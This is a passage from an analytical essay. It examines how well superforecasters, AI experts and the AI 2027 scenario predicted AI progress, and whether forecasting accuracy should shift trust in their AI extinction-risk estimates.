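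Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the AI Digest survey on the 2025 questions, but she then underestimated progress in 2026. In January 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete 24-hour software tasks about half the time. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she went higher because progress might have sped up. The best model at the time managed about five hours. By February, another had reached about 12, though the plausible range was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her end-of-year estimate to more than 100 hours.

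Cotra's experience also shows that extending a trend is harder than it looks, because the forecast depends on whether the trend starts in 2019 or in 2024, when progress sped up. Todd's early forecasts had the same uncertainty.

### How closely has reality followed *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent, or far more capable than humans, by the end of that year. The scenario includes many dated predictions, which its authors have checked against events.

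Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had forecast. At that pace, an event that the scenario places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen after about 32 months, in December 2027.

The overall figure combines very different results. The scenario forecast a score of 85 percent on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, not in June as forecast. But its annualised revenue rose to about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.

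The 65 percent figure also depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average pace of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* instead averages within each category before combining the categories, because its authors thought computing power less central, and gets 58 to 66 percent. This choice is reasonable, but the note explaining it was written after the results were known, and a critic could have preferred to count every prediction equally.

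An error in the original scenario makes one of the results especially ambiguous. METR's 80 percent time horizon was growing at 104 percent of the pace in a central version of the authors' April 2025 model. But the graph they published mistakenly showed faster growth, and the actual time horizon was growing at only 66 percent of that pace. The published graph is the stricter standard because readers could see it before the results arrived.

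In July 2026, the authors raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75 percent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Some of this increase may come from the removal of predictions the authors describe as old. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the large overestimate on SWE-Bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. A later score based on a different list doesn't by itself show that AI had caught up with the scenario.

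Their biggest error was overestimating public attention to AI, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges, although the authors wonder whether they chose a poor measure. They had also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen. The AI Digest's respondents also overestimated public concern. Both groups expected society to react more than it did, and both underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. The scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion, according to Todd.

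The scenario described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later, so even a pace of 75 percent doesn't mean that their forecasts were too fast. In August 2026, Lifland's median date for AI able to replace an AI company's human programmers was January 2030, and Kokotajlo's was November 2027.

Three months later, progress had been faster than both expected. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing AI at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Even in their most aggressive model, this had less than a 4 percent chance of happening. They now expect AI to outperform human AI researchers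 in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

This is weaker evidence than a benchmark result, because METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. But it bears on the most distinctive claim in *AI 2027*, that AI will rapidly accelerate its own development, which the 2025 benchmark scores hardly tested.

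### How the choice of questions changes the verdict

Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated the AI progress of the previous 18 months the most, while AI experts did somewhat better but still underestimated it. He thinks the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

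Todd's judgement about company leaders is the least secure part of the ranking. Superforecasters and LEAP experts gave numerical answers to questions someone else had written. Company leaders make many public statements, often without a clear deadline or definition of success, and Todd chose which to compare after seeing what happened. He graded some of his own informal predictions from March 2025 the same way, and judged about three on track and three or four too slow.

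AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives nearly the opposite impression. The website tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By early September 2026, five of the 11 had been resolved, and only one, about gold-medal performance at the IMO, had come true. The four that failed were predictions that AI would write 90 percent of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that radiologists would become obsolete.

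Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose a company leader predicts that something will happen within six months, and it happens after 15 months. The prediction is a failure on a list of hits and misses, but it is much closer to the actual date than a forecast of ten years. The predictions that get the most attention also tend to be extreme, so a list of them will contain more failures than a list of typical forecasts from the same people.

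How accurate forecasters appear depends on the subject of the questions as well as how they were selected. Open Philanthropy analysed earlier AI forecasts from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. They had overestimated growth in computing power, in measures based on research publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. An organiser could make the same forecasters look too cautious or too excited by choosing more questions of one kind.

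The XPT provides the best comparison between groups, because both superforecasters and experts answered questions that the organisers had fixed years before the outcomes were known. Its results on AI progress favour the experts. LEAP has the same advantages and covers more recent events, but so far it gives little reason to prefer one group over another. The AI Digest also fixed its questions in advance, but no group of sceptics or superforecasters answered them, so its respondents' good results on benchmarks can't be compared with those of people with other views.

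These records also come from a period in which AI progress kept speeding up. Someone who always predicted fast progress would have looked skilled, but would have done badly in a slowdown. The AI Digest survey offers a limited check, because its respondents disagreed about how soon AI would surpass human workers. Those who expected this by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their average score was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

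## Did the more accurate forecasters give different extinction estimates?

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate in the XPT, but some members of each group were more accurate than others. If the more accurate forecasters had given consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction, that would be a reason to move towards their view. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that it had looked for such a pattern and found none.

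### Accuracy and risk estimates in the XPT

Each participant's accuracy score came from the questions that had resolved. These covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI, so the raw errors were in different units, such as dollars, tonnes and years. Combining these errors into an overall score requires a common scale. The institute reports differences in accuracy in standard deviations, which measure the typical spread among scores.

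The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups (quartiles), from least to most accurate, and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. It also calculated the correlation between accuracy and each risk estimate. It found that all the correlations were close to zero, meaning that the estimates showed little tendency to rise or fall with accuracy, and that none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

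The quartile comparison is imprecise. Each quartile has about 42 people. For a group of that size, a 95 percent interval for the median runs roughly from the 15th-lowest answer to the 15th-highest. A few participants put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero, while half the AI experts put it at 3 percent or more. Because the estimates vary so much, the medians of two quartiles could differ several-fold by chance.

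Finding no correlation between accuracy and extinction estimates for several risks also adds less evidence than it seems to, because the correlations partly measure the same relationship. Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks too, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 announcement of the tournament's results.

Karger had told Rodriguez and Harris a year earlier to expect "a muddy picture". The most and least worried participants had given similar short-run forecasts, so the tournament was unlikely to show a strong relationship between accuracy and extinction estimates, whatever happened to AI. Members of one group could still be less accurate individually if their forecasts were more scattered. Karger called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to show who was right.

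### What the result rules out

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a relationship that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. With *n* participants, the smallest correlation that a study can detect with 80 percent power, using the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, is about

2.8 / √(n − 3)

For the XPT's 169 participants, this gives 2.8 / √166 = 0.22, and an exact calculation gives 0.21. The study would probably have missed a much weaker correlation.

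Luck in the accuracy scores makes a relationship harder to see. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between people, with the rest due to chance. If risk estimates have a certain correlation with people's true skill, their correlation with the measured score will on average be smaller:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Suppose the XPT's accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.4, a reasonable assumption for 38 questions on such varied subjects. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.3 × √0.4 = 0.19. The table shows how often a study of 169 people would detect correlations of different sizes.

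| True correlation | Expected observed correlation | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 91% |

If the observed correlation was zero, its 95 percent interval runs from −0.15 to 0.15. Correcting for a reliability of 0.4 widens this to between −0.24 and 0.24. If the observed correlation was 0.05, still close to zero, the corrected interval runs from −0.16 to 0.32. The XPT is therefore good evidence against a strong relationship between skill and worry in either direction, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

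Even a modest correlation between accuracy and extinction estimates could matter. If about two-thirds of participants' extinction estimates lie within a factor of ten of the median, an observed correlation of 0.15 would mean that the typical estimate in the most accurate quarter was about 2.4 times that in the least accurate quarter. A correlation of −0.15 would mean that it was lower by the same factor. Superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates differ by a factor of about eight, so someone choosing between them would want to know about a difference of 2.4 times.

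The sample could have hidden a relationship because the participants were all much better forecasters than the average member of the public, and correlations shrink when everyone has similar skill. Combining the two groups could also have cancelled out opposite patterns, for example if the best experts were less worried than other experts but the best superforecasters were more worried than their peers. Separate correlations for each group would reveal this, but with even less power. With 80 people, a study has 80 percent power only for observed correlations of about 0.31 or more.

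### Would a score based only on AI questions be different?

Few of the 38 questions concerned AI, so someone could do well overall by forecasting hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons accurately while badly misjudging language models. Someone deciding whom to trust about AI might reasonably give the AI questions more weight.

Across the whole sample, accuracy on the AI benchmarks alone would probably correlate positively with extinction estimates, because experts gave the actual results higher probabilities than superforecasters did and also gave higher estimates of extinction. But that correlation would mostly reflect the difference between the two groups. A more informative test would be whether, within each group, the people who best predicted AI progress gave higher extinction estimates than the rest.

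Karger's comments to Rodriguez and Harris suggest that any such difference would be small. XPT participants forecast how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by the end of 2024. Superforecasters expected about $35 million and experts about $65 million. Karger thought both estimates were too low, and that the superforecasters were further off. But Karger also thought that experts who disagreed about trends in training costs did not disagree much about risk.

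A score based on the AI questions would also be less trustworthy than it looked. People who expected language models to improve quickly would have done well on all four AI benchmarks, so a single correct guess about the pace of progress could look like reliable skill. An ordinary reliability check tests whether people who do well on some questions also do well on others, so it can't distinguish the two. A better check would be whether the same people did well in a later period, when AI might progress at a different pace.

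### The people who best predicted other forecasters

Participants who were more accurate at predicting other participants' forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Hadshar gives the median AI risk estimates for the top fifth of scorers in each group.

| AI causes | All superforecasters | Top fifth of superforecasters | All AI experts | Top fifth of AI experts |
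|---|---|---|---|---|
| extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
| catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.46% | 5% | 0.5% |
| catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |

The best-scoring forecasters gave much lower estimates of extinction by 2100. The median for the top fifth of superforecasters is about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters, and the median for the top fifth of experts is about a twelfth of the median for all AI experts. But these top fifths contain only 16 superforecasters and five experts, so the median for the top experts is just the middle of five answers.

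Reciprocal scores depend only on what other participants wrote, so they would be the same whether AI causes extinction in 2060 or never does. They could still be useful if people who understand others' opinions also tend to understand the world. Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with short-range accuracy, but says it is unclear whether the correlation holds for long-range forecasts.

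People with low estimates can also score well at predicting other people's forecasts without any special insight. Suppose one participant puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent and guesses that the median superforecaster will say 4 percent. Another puts it at 0.01 percent and assumes that everyone agrees. The true median was 0.38 percent, so the first guess is off by 3.62 percentage points and the second by only 0.37. If the scoring counts errors in percentage points, the second person does much better without trying to understand anyone else. In the tournament's data, Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, which fits this explanation.

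The finding that people who are good at predicting others are less worried is compatible with the finding that people who are good at predicting events are not. Suppose skill at predicting others has a correlation of 0.3 with short-run accuracy and −0.3 with estimates of risk. If this skill is the only connection between accuracy and risk estimates, their correlation will be 0.3 × −0.3 = −0.09, which is too weak for the XPT to detect reliably.

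The relationship between predicting one's peers accurately and holding particular views may not be general either. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computer systems with minds of their own, asked participants two questions about how others in their field would answer. It then tested about 50 correlations between accuracy on these questions and participants' own views. Four were significant at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce two or three, and none remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The better predictors did tend to expect the number of digital minds to grow faster once there were already many. With only two questions per person, the accuracy scores must have been noisy, so this is weak evidence that no relationship exists.

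### Evidence from other forecasting contests

The AI Digest's survey allows a similar comparison, but between people grouped by when they expected AI to surpass human workers rather than by their extinction estimates. Epoch AI found that those who expected this by 2030 scored no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later (p = 0.39).

This result rules out more than the XPT result does, because the survey had more participants. The p-value implies a 95 percent interval for the difference in averages from about 0.09 in favour of the people who expected human-level AI by 2030 to 0.24 in favour of the others. If the two groups were about the same size, these limits are roughly 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations. We can therefore be fairly confident that the people who expected human-level AI soon were not much more accurate than the others about benchmarks in 2025.

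People can agree about benchmarks while disagreeing about when AI will surpass humans. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away. An important difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. If Erdil is right that the scores reveal little, he could predict them as well as Lifland does and still be right to expect human-level AI much later.

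The survey is even less informative about extinction. Most of its respondents were worried about AI, so there were few sceptics to compare them with. Epoch AI reports scores by expected date, but comparing scores by estimated risk would help more in deciding whose extinction estimates to trust.

Some evidence suggests that good forecasters worry more about AI. A reader commenting on the institute's 2023 announcement discussed the forecasters whom Alexander had singled out after his own 2023 contest for strong results two years in a row or other signs of real skill. They included the forecasting group Samotsvety, the platform Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford, who later came 14th of 421 in the AI Digest survey. All three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader, who shared their views, warned that the sample was tiny, that social ties could explain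 the agreement, and that people who hold those views are more likely to notice such a pattern. A fair test would choose the forecasters by their scores alone, before anyone looked at their views on AI.

### What the 2030 results could add

The next group of XPT questions includes several that are closer to the dispute about AI than benchmark scores are. They cover the date when advanced AI first becomes publicly known, US spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. The institute plans to check whether the people who were accurate by 2024 are still accurate in 2030 and, eventually, in 2050. That would directly test whether accuracy carries over from short forecasts to longer ones, but not whether it carries over from ordinary events to extinction.

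More resolved questions will make the accuracy scores more reliable, but they won't increase the number of participants. If another 38 equally informative questions resolve, a reliability of 0.40 will rise to 0.57. The smallest true correlation that the XPT can detect with 80 percent power will then fall from 0.34 to 0.28. Even perfectly reliable scores would only lower it to 0.21, and it would be higher if the institute can't include some participants.

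The table shows roughly how many people a new study would need for 80 percent power.

| True correlation | Reliability 0.4 | Reliability 0.7 | Perfect reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 215 | 120 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 490 | 280 | 195 |
| 0.1 | 1,960 | 1,120 | 785 |

LEAP is closer to the necessary size. If its accuracy scores reach a reliability of 0.7, the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8 would be almost enough to detect a true correlation of 0.2. Showing that there is no important relationship would take more people. A study with the same reliability would need about 550 to put the true correlation within 0.1 of zero with 95 percent confidence, even if the observed correlation were exactly zero.

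A larger sample could still mislead, because everyone in it lives through the same few years of AI progress. Suppose expecting fast progress has a correlation of 0.3 with giving higher extinction estimates. If AI then advances faster than almost everyone expected, the people with the fastest forecasts will be the most accurate, and accuracy might have a correlation of 0.6 with expecting fast progress. If nothing else connects accuracy with extinction estimates, the correlation between them will be 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If AI instead advances more slowly than almost everyone expected, the 0.6 could become −0.6, and the same people's forecasts would then produce a correlation of −0.18.

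With a panel of several thousand people, researchers would find a statistically significant relationship in both cases, but the two cases have opposite implications for whom to trust. Researchers could reduce this problem by scoring the same people separately over periods of faster and slower AI progress, and on questions that do not depend on the pace of that progress.

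## How far should accuracy on AI progress raise trust about extinction?

In the XPT, individual accuracy had almost no relationship with extinction estimates, but the experts as a group predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did. An observer choosing between the experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent could take that as a reason to lean towards the experts. The observer can calculate how far to lean with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence, but first has to decide how many separate pieces of evidence the AI results provide and how relevant they are to extinction.

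### A worked example

Suppose the observer starts by trusting the two groups equally, which means odds of 1 to 1. Each result multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, the probability the experts gave to what happened divided by the probability the superforecasters gave. For the MATH benchmark, this is 21.4/9.3, or 2.3. With the other three AI results from the XPT, the product is

2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

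At odds of 65 to 1, the observer would have 98.5 percent trust in the experts.

Multiplying the ratios treats the four results as independent. On that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' forecasts imply about 1 in 32,000. Neither group probably believed this, because anyone who learned that AI had done surprisingly well on one test of language models would have expected better scores on the others.

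At the other extreme, a single surprise about how fast language models would improve could explain all four results. The observer can then use the typical ratio, the fourth root of 65, or 2.8, which gives 2.8/3.8, or 74 percent trust in the experts.

The 2.8 is an approximation, because an exact calculation would use the probability each group gave to all four results together. This can't be higher than the probability of the least likely result, which for both groups was gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If the results were so closely linked that the joint probability reached this limit, the ratio would be 8.6/2.3, or 3.7.

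The observer also has to allow for the difference between forecasting benchmarks and forecasting extinction. One way is to raise the ratio to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 turns every ratio into 1, so the AI results count for nothing. A power of 1 treats them as fully relevant. With a power of 0.3, the ratio of 2.8 shrinks to 1.37 and trust in the experts is 58 percent. The blended estimate of extinction by 2100 is then

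0.58 × 3% + 0.42 × 0.38% = 1.9%

The table gives the blended estimate under other choices. The middle row uses an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the four results, which makes them equivalent to 1.6 independent results.

| How the four results count | Ratio | Power 0 | Power 0.3 | Power 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As one surprise | 2.8 to 1 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| As 1.6 independent results | 5.3 to 1 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
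| As four independent results | 65 to 1 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 3.0% |

This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the right power. One way to get 0.3 is to assume that evidence loses a third of its remaining weight at each of three steps, from one subject to another, from short horizons to long ones, and from common events to rare ones, because (2/3)³ is about 0.3.

The groups' own estimates differ by a factor of eight, but the estimates in the table differ by less than a factor of two because the experts' 3 percent already supplies most of the starting average. Evidence for the superforecasters could have a much larger effect. A ratio of 65 to 1 in their favour would cut the blended estimate from 1.7 to 0.4 percent.

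### What the calculation assumes

The most questionable assumption is that one of the two groups is right. Both thought the AI results unlikely, so the results also support people who expected faster progress than either group did. If a third forecaster had given each result a 60 percent chance, compared with the experts' typical 21 percent, the results would favour this forecaster over the experts by 2.8 to 1, as strongly as they favour the experts over the superforecasters.

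If the observer starts with equal trust in all three and counts the results as one fully relevant surprise, trust in the third forecaster rises to 68 percent. The blended estimate then depends mainly on that forecaster's extinction estimate. The blend would be about 18 percent if the third forecaster gave 25 percent, and 0.8 percent if they gave 0.1 percent. Both estimates are possible, because someone can expect fast progress and little danger.

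Using a power also assumes that every result carries at least a little information about extinction. Enough correct benchmark forecasts would then push trust in the experts as close to 100 percent as anyone liked. But the doubt may be about whether skill transfers at all. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that whichever group better understands AI progress is also right about extinction, and a 70 percent chance that the two things are unrelated. Trust in the experts is then

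0.3 × 74% + 0.7 × 50% = 57%

This is almost the same as before, except that trust in the experts could not exceed 65 percent, and the blended estimate could not exceed 2.1 percent, however many benchmarks they predicted correctly. This version seems closer to the real dispute, since further benchmark results don't show whether benchmarks are relevant.

Averaging the two groups' percentages makes sense if one group is right and the observer doesn't know which. An observer who thinks the truth lies between the two estimates might instead take the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 1.1 percent before any evidence and 1.8 percent after one fully relevant surprise. Choosing one average over the other changes the estimate by about as much as the AI results do.

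The example also uses estimates from 2022 and leaves out event evidence.

### Does accuracy transfer between subjects?

In a 2026 *PNAS* study of forecasting accuracy, Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The first three are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. The forecasts covered twelve subjects, with horizons from hours to years.

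The platforms were well calibrated overall, according to the study's summary, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). But *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026), a Russian-language report on the study, adds that the platforms made consistent errors in some of the most important subjects. They overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events involving elections.

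So a good overall record can hide a consistent error in one subject. Even the subject categories may be too broad. The platforms tended to overestimate technology, but the XPT forecasts underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, so correcting them for a general tendency to overestimate technology would have made them worse. The study also scored whole platforms, so it doesn't show whether the best election forecasters are also the best technology forecasters.

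Patterns in accuracy can also vary between platforms on the same subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that the calibration of political contracts on Kalshi differed clearly between large trades and the smallest ones. Polymarket seemed to have a weaker version of this pattern, but it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for trades in the same market being related. The four AI results raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

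The XPT offers some evidence that forecasting skill transfers between subjects. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitics and economics, yet they were far more accurate than educated members of the public on questions that included carbon capture and AI. This might reflect general forecasting skill, or just greater effort and interest. The experts also beat the public, so the result gives no reason to trust superforecasters more than experts, or the reverse.

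Skill at forecasting AI may also not transfer to forecasting its effects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI built them on technical questions and have done worse on politics, geopolitics and culture. One example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. It correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then develop into agents, and it put the largest training run of 2024 at around 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. But it predicted a large surge in AI propaganda, an internet split along ideological lines and AI persuasion that would shift people's political views. Kokotajlo has since said that the propaganda was less extensive than expected and that the forecast about persuasion was probably wrong.

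Nardo sorted these forecasts after the results were known, and the categories aren't sharply separated. The mostly technical successes include a prediction that chatbots would talk about their feelings while companies shape what they say, which is at least partly about culture. One person's essay is also too little evidence for a general rule. Still, the failed predictions were mostly about harms that did not reach the expected scale. An extinction estimate is also a forecast of harm, and it depends partly on how governments and the public respond to AI. If the essay is typical, a good record on AI capabilities should earn less trust about extinction than a good record on AI's social effects.

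### Does accuracy last over decades?

Tetlock's research on expert judgement began with a disagreement much like the one about AI. In the 1980s, respected analysts held fundamentally different views of how the Cold War was going, which led Tetlock to wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

The later study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, which scored forecasts reaching up to 25 years ahead, is the closest available test of long-range accuracy. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation, which counts in the AI experts' favour because it suggests that knowledge of a dangerous technology can remain useful for decades. But the spread of nuclear weapons already had decades of history by 1988, when the first of those forecasts were made, and AI capable of causing extinction has none. The study also compared specialists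 and generalists as groups, so it doesn't show whether the people with the best scores after three years still had the best scores after 25.

More encouragingly, NEWSru.co.il reports that the *PNAS* study found the platforms were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when much of the relevant information was not yet available. Forecasts became more accurate as the deadline approached, mainly because forecasters got better at telling which events would happen.

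Forecasters who know little about an event can stay calibrated by keeping close to the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. This works for elections and product launches because there have been many of them. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases, so forecasters have to choose which other events to compare it with, and the two camps disagree about that choice. Good calibration on forecasts made a year before a deadline is therefore weak evidence that forecasts made in 2022 about the year 2100 are well calibrated.

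### Can anyone show skill at forecasting rare events?

A calibrated record on rare events takes a very long time to build. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of a series of independent disasters and another gives 0.1 percent. Each disaster that doesn't happen favours the second forecaster by a ratio of 0.999 to 0.99. If we start with even odds on which forecaster is right, it would take about 254 questions without a disaster to reach ten to one in favour of the second. One disaster would then return the odds to roughly even.

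Questions also have to be resolved correctly, and ambiguity matters more when events are rare. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* reports that Metaculus annuls about 8 percent of its questions because of ambiguity and other problems. In the example above, a single question wrongly marked as a disaster would cancel the evidence from all the others.

Even for ordinary events, FutureSearch estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to distinguish a great forecaster from a good one. Only 38 of the XPT's questions have resolved. Many of those were about unlikely events that did not happen, and on such questions the lowest forecasts score best regardless of the reasoning behind them. A person who automatically gives tiny probabilities to unfamiliar dangers would look skilled until one of those dangers occurred.

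The *PNAS* study had enough questions to check forecasts of 1 percent, but events given a 1 percent chance on prediction markets are mostly ordinary but unlikely ones, such as a weak candidate winning an election. Forecasters can learn from hundreds of earlier elections how often that happens. Accuracy on such questions doesn't show that they can tell a 3 percent chance of extinction from a 0.3 percent chance. Karger described a large change in people's estimates when they are asked for odds instead of percentages, which is a reason to doubt that their very low estimates are precise enough for such comparisons.

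### AI forecasters as a test of transfer

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters, which made possible a recent test of whether that ability extends to AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions drawn from forecasting platforms and from data such as share prices and conflict statistics. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the platform questions, Cassi AI's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

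That comparison has a weakness, because the superforecasters last answered the benchmark's questions in 2024 and the institute had to extrapolate from those results. But a direct contest on Metaculus had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system.

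Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' services, disputes that AI has caught up with them. Its *Not So Fast* says language models have not equalled superforecasters in the company's client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also points out that Metaculus's contest questions are all short-term.

The AI systems that forecast ordinary questions well still made the usual error of underestimating AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In November, Alpöge, working with Claude, found a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 5 percent chance still happen one time in twenty. But this miss fits a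 pattern of forecasts that were too low every year, and Alexander calls AI an anomaly among forecasting subjects. Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that there is a real problem to explain.

The AI systems' error narrows the possible explanations. Critics sometimes attribute the superforecasters' low AI forecasts to their social circle or to a lack of interest in the subject. Neither applies to a language model that can read all the relevant research in minutes. De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters' main advantage is being able to ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates and detailed analysis. (De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes one of these systems.) The same method may have made them too slow to expect something that had never happened before.

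However, the AI systems may not have reached their forecasts independently. *The copier line* examines 423,396 resolved forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, which suggests that it mostly copied the price with slight adjustments. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none scored significantly better after correction for the number of tests. If AI systems partly copy the human crowd, their agreement with it about AI progress is not independent evidence, and they may be repeating the crowd's error.

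### Did one habit cause both the AI errors and the low risk estimates?

There are three main positions on what the superforecasters' errors mean. The one most favourable to the experts is that superforecasters start from base rates and demand strong evidence before moving away from them. On this view, because AI has no close precedent, this habit made both their benchmark forecasts and their extinction estimates too low. If so, the benchmark results would be highly relevant to judging the extinction estimates, and the power in the calculation should be close to 1.

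Some evidence is consistent with this habit. Superforecasters were too low on all four XPT results, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration defended their low estimates partly by pointing to how long humans have survived. But the habit can't fully explain those estimates. The median sceptic also expected powerful AI by 2100 but still put the risk of catastrophe at about 0.1 percent. So most of the disagreement must be about later stages of the argument, such as whether powerful AI would turn against people.

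The benchmark errors also had causes with no obvious connection to extinction. Todd, who is far from an AI sceptic, made many of them too. One was to treat a rise in a benchmark score from 10 to 12 percent as equivalent to a rise from 2 to 4 percent. Scores tend to multiply at that stage, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Todd had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025, and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. A forecaster can make the same correction without changing their view of whether AI is dangerous.

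The better forecasters relied on the past no less than the others did, but they chose better history to extrapolate from. Nardo attributes their success on capabilities largely to taking steady trends seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. There is no trend in AI-caused extinctions to extend, so the skill that helped them forecast benchmarks can't be used to forecast extinction.

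A direct test would be to collect new extinction estimates from the superforecasters who have corrected their expectations of AI progress. If the same habit caused both errors, those estimates should rise sharply. Between 2025 and 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's importance, but most still expected its effects on the US to be positive. This is weak evidence against a single habit, since a person can expect mostly good effects and still see a small chance of disaster.

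### Is a general record the best guide when there is no feedback?

The strongest case for superforecasters is that an observer should rely on general calibration when a subject offers no feedback. AI experts can spend years developing theories of catastrophe without any event exposing a mistake. Superforecasters have at least shown, on hundreds of questions, that their probabilities roughly match how often events happen.

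Superforecasters' caution can be an advantage. Good Judgment describes superforecasters who barely changed their forecasts of a US interest rate decision in response to prominent news, because the Federal Reserve itself had not signalled anything. They turned out to be right. In the XPT, similar caution gave superforecasters smaller errors than climate experts on green hydrogen and carbon capture.

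But the *PNAS* results show that good calibration in general doesn't guarantee good calibration on a particular subject. Superforecasters' forecasts about AI, the subject in dispute, have repeatedly been too low. The argument also holds only if superforecasters are better calibrated than the competing experts, and the two groups were about equally accurate across the XPT's resolved questions. Superforecasters' longer record is a reason to trust them over an untested expert, but it gives them no clear advantage over the experts in the tournament.

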